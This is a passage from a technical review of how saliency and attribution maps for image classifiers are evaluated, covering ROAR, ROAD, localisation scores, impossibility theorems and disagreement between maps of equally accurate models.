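A fall in probability after deletion might only mean that the network classifies damaged images poorly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

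Their remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps.

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better map.

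Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, which made the bad ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

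They then applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods and variants, training five networks for each method and each share of removed pixels. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

| What ranked the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
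| Random order | 63.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% |

Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest hurt the classifier's performance less than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores of each noisy copy before averaging them, did far better than random selection.

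The basic methods did poorly partly because their scores are signed. Ranking by signed score puts strongly negative pixels last, even if they greatly affect the output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the basic methods did slightly better than random. This gain is too small to explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which the researchers left as an open question.

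The retrained network is also no longer the one the map describes. Suppose a cat classifier uses only the ears and a faithful map highlights them. Once the ears are removed from the images, a new network can learn to recognise cats by the snout. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundant features. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal so that a sudden fall can reveal a group of redundant features.

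*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features, while removing features without retraining tests the particular model. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns what matters to overall accuracy, not to any specific prediction. ROAR is therefore more useful for learning what models can use in a set of images than for checking one model's decision.

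### ROAD, a cheaper test of the original model

Retraining can also mislead because the new network can learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a gap on the same side. The new network only has to find the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

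Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

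Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to find. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x_ij = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If some neighbours are missing too, their equations depend on one another and have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise then hides the exact linear relation, which a network could otherwise learn to detect.

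The new filling made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With a constant colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so the order of removal largely determined which method won. With the new filling, it was 0.61. The correlation between results with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

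ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. For anyone studying a particular classifier, the greater advantage is that ROAD scores the original network. Its filled-in images are still not real photographs, but the high correlation suggests that this affects the ranking of methods much less than it does when the fill is a constant colour.

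### Why blurry maps score well

Both ROAR and ROAD favour maps that highlight compact areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed this on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, using two kinds of random mask that contain no information about the model. When they removed 90% of the pixels at scattered positions, a retrained network still reached 62.0% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was only 5.3%. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a large rectangle can hide the whole bird.

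They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring gave no clear result for Grad-CAM in ROAR, probably because Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth. Across the methods in their original form, a measure of how blurry the masks were accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

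Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which a useless map gets a better ROAR score than a faithful one. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is random. One model uses the first pixel and another uses the second, and a faithful map highlights whichever pixel the model uses. A map that always highlights the first pixel ignores the model, but it scores better because removing that pixel removes all the information about the label.

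This makes the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the regions they remove. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar effect, in which smoothing its maps raised their ROAR results to about Grad-CAM's level.

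Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the score. Comparing each map with an equally blurry random map would be a stricter check than comparing it with scattered random pixels. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses the wider problem of unstable rankings with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates methods across multiple settings.

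### Comparing maps with human outlines

Localisation tests compare the map with an object that people have marked, so they do not need damaged images. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel is inside the marked area. It ignores the rest of the map, and a large object is easy to hit by chance.

Intersection over union (IoU) uses the whole highlighted area. The user first picks a threshold and keeps only the pixels above it:

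IoU = (area in both the highlight and the outline) / (area in either of them)

If the object fills 20 cells of a grid and the highlight covers 30, of which 15 are on the object, the IoU is 15 / (20 + 30 − 15) = 0.43. A different threshold would give a different score for the same map.

Average precision needs no threshold. The user ranks the pixels from highest to lowest score. For each pixel on the object, the user calculates what share of the pixels ranked at or above it are on the object, then averages these shares. If an object has three pixels, ranked first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92. A random ranking scores about the fraction of the image that the object covers, so 0.3 is no better than chance for an object that covers 30% of the image.

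All three measures assume that the model uses the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road. A faithful map highlights the road and therefore gets a lower localisation score. If a classifier relies entirely on a watermark in the corner, a faithful map has an IoU of zero with an animal elsewhere in the picture. A blurred spot drawn in the middle of the picture, without using any network, would usually score higher.

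Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained classifiers to tell zebras from horses. They averaged the saliency over each named part of the images. The watermark received 0.0135 per pixel, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. The map is useful because it highlights a region outside the animal, but a test against the zebra's outline would give it a lower score for that.

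### Seven methods on chest X-rays

Researchers compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from 500 patients, and three others independently outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The researchers tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, occlusion and Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern shared by the feature maps regardless of class. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best.

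Grad-CAM's average IoU was still 24% below the human benchmark's, and its hit rate, a measure similar to the pointing game, was 29% below. The IoU gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. The maps did worst on small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. The researchers suspect that the coarse grid is part of the reason, since Grad-CAM had only 14 by 14 cells for X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. Human outlines are also an imperfect standard. For two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines more than the benchmark radiologists did.

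A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its saliency maps located a finding. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but the IoU for these devices was only 0.16, and the brightest point fell on a device in 36% of cases. For a given finding, however, the maps overlapped the outlines better when the network was more confident.

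These scores are for pooled maps. The researchers saved 120 checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights from different points in training and different training runs. For each finding, they averaged the maps from the ten checkpoints that classified it best. The pooled maps had a higher IoU than the best single checkpoint's maps for all ten findings and a higher hit rate for six, but they still fell short of the radiologists.

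As with the glaucoma maps, the outlines alone cannot show whether the networks or the maps were wrong. Covering the outlined area and recording the change in the network's output would help determine which.

### Planted signals

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making images in which they know where the information is. Yang and colleagues did this in the tests with planted patterns described earlier. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) does it with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the null block contains a square with two diagonals that is the same for every class. Either block can be on top.

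Each image contained a digit block, which determined the class, and a null block, which did not. A map of what determines the class should therefore highlight only the digit. The gradients of a standard ResNet18 and of a simpler fully connected network highlighted both blocks, while the gradients of adversarially robust networks highlighted only the digit.

When the digit is at the bottom, the gradient also highlights the top, because other images in the dataset have their digit there. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They proved that it happens in a simplified version of the task, for a standard network with one very wide hidden layer.

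The gradient can still be a correct measure of sensitivity despite the leak. The network has learned to look for digits in both positions, so faint marks in the null block could change its output. However, the map does not show which block determined the class of this image. A user who wants to know that needs a measure of contribution or necessity, in the terms used earlier.

On ordinary photographs nobody knows where the signal is, so Shah and colleagues used a variant of ROAR called DiffROAR. They trained one network on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the lowest-ranked ones, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means the pixels with small gradients were more informative. On four image collections, the gradients of standard networks sometimes failed this test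 badly, while those of robust networks passed consistently. DiffROAR still relies on retrained networks, so the researchers needed BlockMNIST to confirm the result.

### What complete and linear scores cannot show

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) limits what users can infer from a large family of attribution methods. It applies to methods that satisfy completeness, as defined earlier, and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

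A score with these properties may not show how the model would respond if a region changed. Suppose the brightness of one patch adds some amount to the logit, independently of everything else. By linearity, the patch's score depends only on the function that maps brightness to this amount. By completeness, the score equals the function's value for the photograph minus its value for the baseline. The function's values at other brightness levels don't affect the score.

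| Brightness of the patch | 0 (baseline) | 0.5 (photograph) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added by model A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Points added by model B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The patch scores 2 in both models, but slightly brightening it raises the logit in model A and lowers it in model B. The user can't tell from the score which effect brightening will have.

The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain such alternatives, as neural networks are. Under these conditions, a user who has only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at two common tasks: working out how to change an input to get a different decision, and identifying spurious features, including shortcuts. The full result does not apply to simple models, but the same methods still give wrong answers about changed inputs with significant probability.

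The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Grad-CAM is not generally complete for pixels either. The fact that the theorem does not apply to a method is not evidence that the method works.

The theorem does not apply to direct experiments. To find out what happens at a brightness of 0.6, the user can brighten the patch to that level and run the model once. To check whether a suspected watermark affects predictions, the user can paint it out of a hundred images and count how many predictions change. These tests do not depend on an attribution method, although the edited images should look as natural as possible. A saliency map can still help the user choose which regions to test.

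Other proofs show that several reasonable requirements are hard to satisfy at once. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that scores cannot add up to the output itself without a baseline. If a classifier returns 5 for every image, no pixel affects the output, so every pixel must score zero, but the scores would have to add up to 5. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature one score can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

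*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when several models fit the data well. If one model relies more on the left ear and another on the right, a ranking faithful to both would have to put each ear above the other. Averaging over a balanced set of models gives stable scores but no longer ranks the features within a correlated group.

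### When methods disagree about one model

Users who apply several explanation methods to the same model often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They did not compare the scores themselves, since different methods use different scales. The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, so two lists of five with three features in common score 0.6.

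In a test with a ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs, agreement between saliency methods depended heavily on the image units they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same large segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

A correlation near zero between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients does not show that either method is faulty, because SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and Integrated Gradients measures contribution. In the toy cat classifier, those two measures ranked the parts in opposite orders. Comparing noisy maps pixel by pixel is also a strict test. The high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is equally weak evidence that both are right, because the two methods work similarly. Hinns and Martens found that six methods largely agreed on which parts of a Chihuahua mattered, but their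 procedure made the methods look more alike by placing any part the segmentation software had missed at the bottom of every method's ranking.

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between conflicting explanations of a network's predictions. The network predicted a risk score from seven facts about criminal defendants, not from images. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition.

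Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or one with good documentation, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a user is likely to discard a map that highlights a watermark instead of the animal, even if the classifier does rely on the watermark.

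## Measuring how much maps differ between equally accurate models

Two networks can give every image the same label and still have completely different gradient maps. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved this for two-class classifiers and then measured how much the maps of trained networks differ. Other studies have found anything from near-perfect agreement to almost none. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measured similarity and how much of each network they retrained.

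### Same labels, different gradients

A two-class classifier computes a score and returns its sign as the label. Let g be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function of the image, even one unrelated to the task. According to the theorem, a second classifier exists that gives every image the same label as the first, but its score has the same gradient as g everywhere except within a distance ε/2 of the decision boundary, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The proof constructs this second classifier in four steps.

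1. Divide the space of images into connected regions with the same label.
2. In each positive region, set the new score to g − inf g + c, where inf g is the lower limit of g and c is a small positive number. This score is always positive.
3. In each negative region, set it to g − sup g − c, where sup g is the upper limit of g. This score is always negative.
4. Within ε/2 of the boundary, multiply the score by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary, so that it passes through zero without a jump.

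The second and third steps only add constants to g, which leaves its gradient unchanged.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 1, and the first classifier labels the image "positive" if x₁ is above 0.5. With g = x₂ and c = 0.1, the new score is x₂ + 0.1 for positive images and x₂ − 1.1 for negative ones. The new labels still depend only on x₁, but the gradient of the score is (0, 1) almost everywhere, so a gradient map highlights only x₂.

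Integrated Gradients does better here if its path crosses the boundary. From a baseline of (0, 0) to the image (1, 1), the score rises from −1.1 to 1.1. When ε is very small, the method attributes about 1.2 of this rise to the first pixel and 1 to the second. The first pixel's share comes entirely from the narrow strip around the boundary, which a plain gradient at the image misses.

Subtracting the average logit doesn't help here, although it removed the arbitrary function in Srinivas and Fleuret's argument. With two classes, the score in the theorem is already the difference between the logits. The two classifiers agree on the labels but can differ in how confident they are.

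### Retraining the same network

The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that training produces them. Black and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks on each of two image collections, using different random seeds for the initial weights. The collections were Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a set of 5,000 images of colon tissue in eight classes. For each test image, they compared the plain gradient maps from 40 pairs of networks. As a baseline, they compared the maps of different images within one network.

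| Collection and measure | Different images, same network | Same image, different networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, structural similarity | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, correlation | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, overlap of top 5 pixels | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Colon tissue, structural similarity | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Colon tissue, correlation | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Colon tissue, overlap of top 5 pixels | 0.00 | 0.63 |

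Measured by structural similarity, Fashion-MNIST maps changed more when the network changed than when the image did. The baseline similarity between one network's maps of different images may be high because the network is small. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, and a small network may behave somewhat like one. The top five pixels, however, overlapped only between maps of the same image.

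The colon networks agreed much better, but this may be partly because they all started from the same ImageNet weights, while the Fashion-MNIST networks had no shared starting weights. Black and colleagues also trained networks that differed only in one missing training image. On Fashion-MNIST, the structural similarity of their maps was 0.62, still below a baseline of 0.78. On colon tissue it was 0.81, almost the same as with new seeds.

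Black and colleagues found that averaging maps across networks made them more alike. They averaged the maps of 5, 10, 15 or 20 networks for the class that most of the group predicted, then compared the averages of different groups. They describe the increase in similarity as linear in the number of networks, although it must eventually level off because the measures cannot exceed 1. Averaging roughly doubled agreement on key measures across all seven of their datasets, five of which did not contain images.

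The same study also tested ensembles that give no answer when the vote is too close. At the study's usual 5% significance level, an ensemble of five models never answers, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Ensembles of 20 gave no answer on 3.6% of Fashion-MNIST images and 1.9% of colon images. Excluding undecided cases made the maps noticeably more stable only on datasets with many such cases, such as a small one on credit risk.

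### Training a classifier to tell the maps apart

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found much less agreement with a different measure. They trained a logistic regression to tell which of two models a map came from. If M is its accuracy, the separability of models a and b is

S_ab = 2 × |M − 0.5|

and the consistency of a group of models is 1 minus the average separability of its pairs. An accuracy of 50% means the regression can only guess, which gives a consistency of 1. An accuracy of 75% gives 0.5, and perfect accuracy gives 0.

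They varied the random seed, the order of the training images and the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). The table shows their results for SHAP maps, with the average regression accuracy each result implies. The X-ray networks were trained to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid.

| Model | Images | Consistency | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST digits | 0.94 | 53% |
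| ResNet18 | MNIST digits | 0 | 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNets | MNIST digits | 0.22 | 89% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 0.33 | 83% |
| Ensemble of 3 DenseNet-121s | Chest X-rays | 0.34 | 83% |

A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin. Its training problem has essentially one solution, so retraining should return nearly the same model, which explains its high consistency. Its score is not directly comparable with the DenseNets' score because it was measured on digits rather than X-rays.

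Separability is a strict measure because the regression can use any regular difference, however small. Suppose the maps of two models are identical except that a corner pixel always scores 0.01 in one and 0 in the other. The maps correlate almost perfectly, but the regression can separate them every time, so the consistency is 0. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that detects small changes. They also tried standard statistical tests, but these gave p-values of zero for every pair of different networks, so they couldn't show how much the networks differed.

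The measure can also miss large disagreements. Suppose the second model gives each photograph the map that the first gives to some other photograph. The models disagree about every image but produce the same collection of maps, so the regression does no better than chance and the consistency is 1. Separability measures whether a model's maps have a recognisable pattern of their own, not whether two models highlight the same part of a given image.

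This helps explain why averaging made maps more similar in the first study but barely changed consistency on X-rays in the second. Suppose the scores of two networks at one pixel differ by 0.2 on average, and each score varies by about 0.1 from image to image for reasons specific to that network. Averaging three networks divides both numbers by √3, to about 0.12 and 0.06. The maps are closer together, but the difference is still twice the variation, so the regression separates them as easily as before.

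Other differences between the studies may matter too. The X-ray ensemble had only three members, each trained on part of the data. Watson and colleagues also explained its combined output instead of averaging the members' maps. Their ensemble of ten ResNets did improve on a single ResNet18, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

### Agreement within and across architectures

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared six pretrained architectures. Their models predicted 25 participants' average authenticity ratings of AI-generated pictures, rather than classifying objects. The researchers kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a small network on top of it ten times, with different seeds and different splits of the images into training and validation sets.

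The table shows how similar the ten maps of an image were within each architecture, averaged over the test images. The overlap columns give the intersection over union of the top 5% of pixels.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap | LIME correlation | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
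| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Keeping the pretrained networks fixed inflates these figures. Grad-CAM added up the same feature maps for all ten versions, and only their weights in the sum could differ. The high correlations therefore show that the small networks learned to use the same features, not that retraining a whole ResNet152 would give the same map.

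To compare architectures, Re Depaolini and Hasson first averaged each architecture's ten Grad-CAM maps. Even these averages agreed only weakly to moderately, though agreement was high for some images. LIME maps agreed less. Pixel masking, which covers square patches of three sizes around every pixel, gave correlations near zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Masking took so long that the researchers used only one version of each architecture and did not measure agreement within architectures. The near-zero correlations could therefore partly reflect noise in the masking maps.

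They also averaged the predictions of all 60 models. This average correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best architecture. They made masking maps for the averaged prediction, which took several hours per image, but did not test whether a second ensemble would produce similar maps. LIME was not a good substitute because, although it imitated the ensemble's output fairly well, its maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the masking maps.

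Two studies of medical images also compared maps between retrained copies of one architecture and between different architectures. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) used rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM maps were the most similar across architectures and SmoothGrad maps the least. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used structural similarity. Most methods gave more similar maps for two copies of one architecture than for two different architectures, but SmoothGrad did the opposite in one comparison. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most consistent method overall.

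### Choosing a measure and a baseline

Smoothing affects most similarity measures, so a comparison between methods partly reflects how blurry their maps are.

| Measure | High when the maps have | Effect of smoothing both maps |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | The same order of pixels across the image | Usually rises, and chance values vary more |
| Top-k overlap | The same highest-scoring pixels | Usually rises, because small shifts matter less |
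| Structural similarity | The same local patterns | Usually rises |
| Consistency, from separability | No regular difference between models | May stay the same |

Blurring can raise the top-k overlap between two maps without moving their highlights closer together. If each map highlights a single pixel and the highlights are two pixels apart in the same row, the maps have no overlap. If blurring turns each highlight into a square of 9 by 9 pixels, the squares share 7 of their 9 columns, or 78% of their area.

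Smoothing also makes a high correlation more likely by chance. For unrelated maps, the standard deviation of the rank correlation is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of independent values. It is about 0.004 for 224 by 224 independent pixels but 0.14 for a 7 by 7 grid. Two unrelated Grad-CAM maps can easily have a correlation of 0.2 on one image. Enlarging them to full size does not add independent values.

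Separability behaves differently because blurring is a fixed linear operation. As long as the blur does not erase information completely, a logistic regression can compensate by changing its weights.

Two random maps share 25% of their top 25% of pixels on average, so an observed top-k overlap of 40% is only 15 percentage points above chance. Subtracting chance and rescaling so that identical maps score 1 gives (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. Intersection over union gives lower numbers than top-k overlap for the same maps. DenseNet161's intersection over union of 0.41 means that two maps shared about 58% of their top pixels.

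Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, compared many models at once with two measures designed for human raters. They applied them to features of driving scenes rather than pixels. Fleiss' kappa treats each model as a rater that marks every feature as important or unimportant:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. For saliency maps, P_e must account for how few pixels are marked as important. If each map marks its top 5% of pixels, two random maps agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of pixels on average, mostly pixels that neither map marks. Setting P_e to 0.5 would give these unrelated maps a kappa of 0.81.

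The second measure, Kendall's W, compares complete rankings. For m models and n features, it is

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For unrelated rankings it averages 1/m, which is 0.5 for two models but only 0.1 for ten, so values from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

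A similarity score between two models' maps means little without reference points, whichever measure is used. The similarity between one model's maps of different images provides a lower reference point, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. The similarity between repeated runs of the method on one model and one image provides an upper one. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, two LIME runs on the same ordinary ResNet-50 had a structural similarity of only 0.56, so if two different models reach 0.50 with the same settings, they are almost as similar as LIME's randomness allows. For smooth maps, equally smooth random maps provide a third useful comparison.

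The report should also state how the researchers prepared the maps, because scaling the scores can change structural similarity but not rank correlation, and taking absolute values can change both. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to run from −1 to 1 and noted that this discards information such as the sum of the scores in an Integrated Gradients map.

### The Rashomon set and the sources of disagreement

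Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well on the same task a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If L(f) is the error of model f and L* is the lowest error of any model under consideration, the set contains every model with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

If the best model has an error of 7% and ε is 1 percentage point, every model with an error of at most 8% belongs to the set. Nobody can list all such neural networks, so researchers train a limited number and keep those within the tolerance. Many of the trained models may fall outside it. Spieker and colleagues kept all 100 of their decision-tree models but only 32 of their 116 neural networks.

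Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on sets of equally accurate models and proposed a broader definition, under which two models belong to the same set only if they perform similarly on every measure that matters. This definition is useful for image classifiers because a network that relies on a hospital marker in X-rays can be as accurate as one that relies on the lungs. Adding accuracy on unmarked X-rays as a second criterion would put the two networks in different sets.

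They also distinguish deliberate choices from arbitrary ones, such as the random seed, and from conventional ones, which developers make out of habit. Conventional choices can make models more alike. If every developer starts from the same popular pretrained network, the models' maps may agree because of that network. This may partly explain the high agreement on colon tissue.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 ResNet-20 networks on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 to test three arbitrary choices separately and together. One group varied only in the initial weights, another only in the order of the training images, a third only in which units dropout switched off, and a fourth in all three. The researchers made maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, then measured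 the top-k overlap between maps from pairs of networks that predicted the same class.

On images, the source of randomness made little difference to the overlap. In smaller networks trained on tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from different starting points, but they used different architectures for images and tables, so they could not test this.

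Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points admitted many more networks to the Rashomon set but barely changed the overlap of their image maps. A slightly stricter accuracy limit is therefore unlikely to make the maps agree better. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two networks in the set predicted different classes. Anyone comparing maps across models should therefore fix the class in advance or, as Apicella and colleagues did, compare only pairs of models that predict the same class.

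### Real differences and noise in the method

Two maps may differ because of the models or because of the attribution method. Methods that use random numbers, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, are the easiest to check because the user can run them twice on the same model. Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a mask that changes the prediction, can also start from a random mask. Bansal and colleagues found that its maps varied with the starting mask, though less for robust networks.

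A plain gradient gives the same map every time, so repeating the calculation can't show how noisy the map is. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) explains that the scattered pixels in a map may be important to the network's decision, or may reflect meaningless local changes in the gradient. The user can add noise to the image that is too faint to see and recompute the map. If this changes the map as much as switching to another model does, we can learn little about what the two models rely on from the difference between their maps.

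Watson and colleagues attribute the differences they found to the networks because both SHAP and Integrated Gradients showed them, and because the middle layers of networks trained with different random seeds also differed. These are good reasons, but they do not show how much of the difference was noise. When they compared a model with itself, the statistical distances were exactly zero, so the two sets of maps must have been identical. Comparing maps of slightly altered images would have been a more informative test of noise.

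Scoring larger regions can remove some of the noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of an image, such as the cells of a 16 by 16 grid, and correlates the rankings of different models. The correlations stayed stable when ResNet50 and InceptionV3 networks were retrained from other seeds, although attribution maps can vary between seeds. A user who only needs to know whether models rely on a dog's head or the grass therefore loses little by averaging the scores within each region.

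Methods that alter the image can introduce a further difference between maps. If two networks treat all real photographs alike but one responds strongly to grey squares, their occlusion and LIME maps may differ. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations should reflect differences in how models handle realistic inputs and ignore differences that appear only on unrealistic ones. Their test checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output on real examples. They developed it for tabular data, where selecting a few features is simpler than with pixels.

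Evidence from outside the maps can also help show whether differences between them are just noise. In the study of authenticity ratings, the VGG networks produced different Grad-CAM maps from the other architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson also found that the VGG predictions mostly followed the technical quality of the pictures. After they removed the influence of quality, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was near zero for both VGG networks but 0.15 to 0.24 for the others. The networks therefore used different information, and the difference in their maps was probably not just noise.

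For a single image, the user can cover a region that only one model's map highlights and measure how far each model's output falls. If only that model's output falls, the models probably do differ in how much they rely on the region. If both fall about equally, the other map has missed a region that its model uses. If neither falls, the highlighting may be noise, or another part of the image may supply the same information, as one ear did for the other in the toy cat classifier.

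## Combining maps from several models into one

A consensus map combines the maps that several models produce for the same image and class. Papers use similar names, such as "ensemble" or "aggregate" maps, for two other operations that have different purposes.

One approach combines several attribution methods on a single model. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, averaged the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and two other maps of one network. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) compares several ways to combine maps when the methods contradict each other. The combined map describes only one network, so agreement between the methods is not evidence that other networks use the same regions. The map can also be hard to interpret, since the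 average of a sensitivity and a contribution has no clear meaning.

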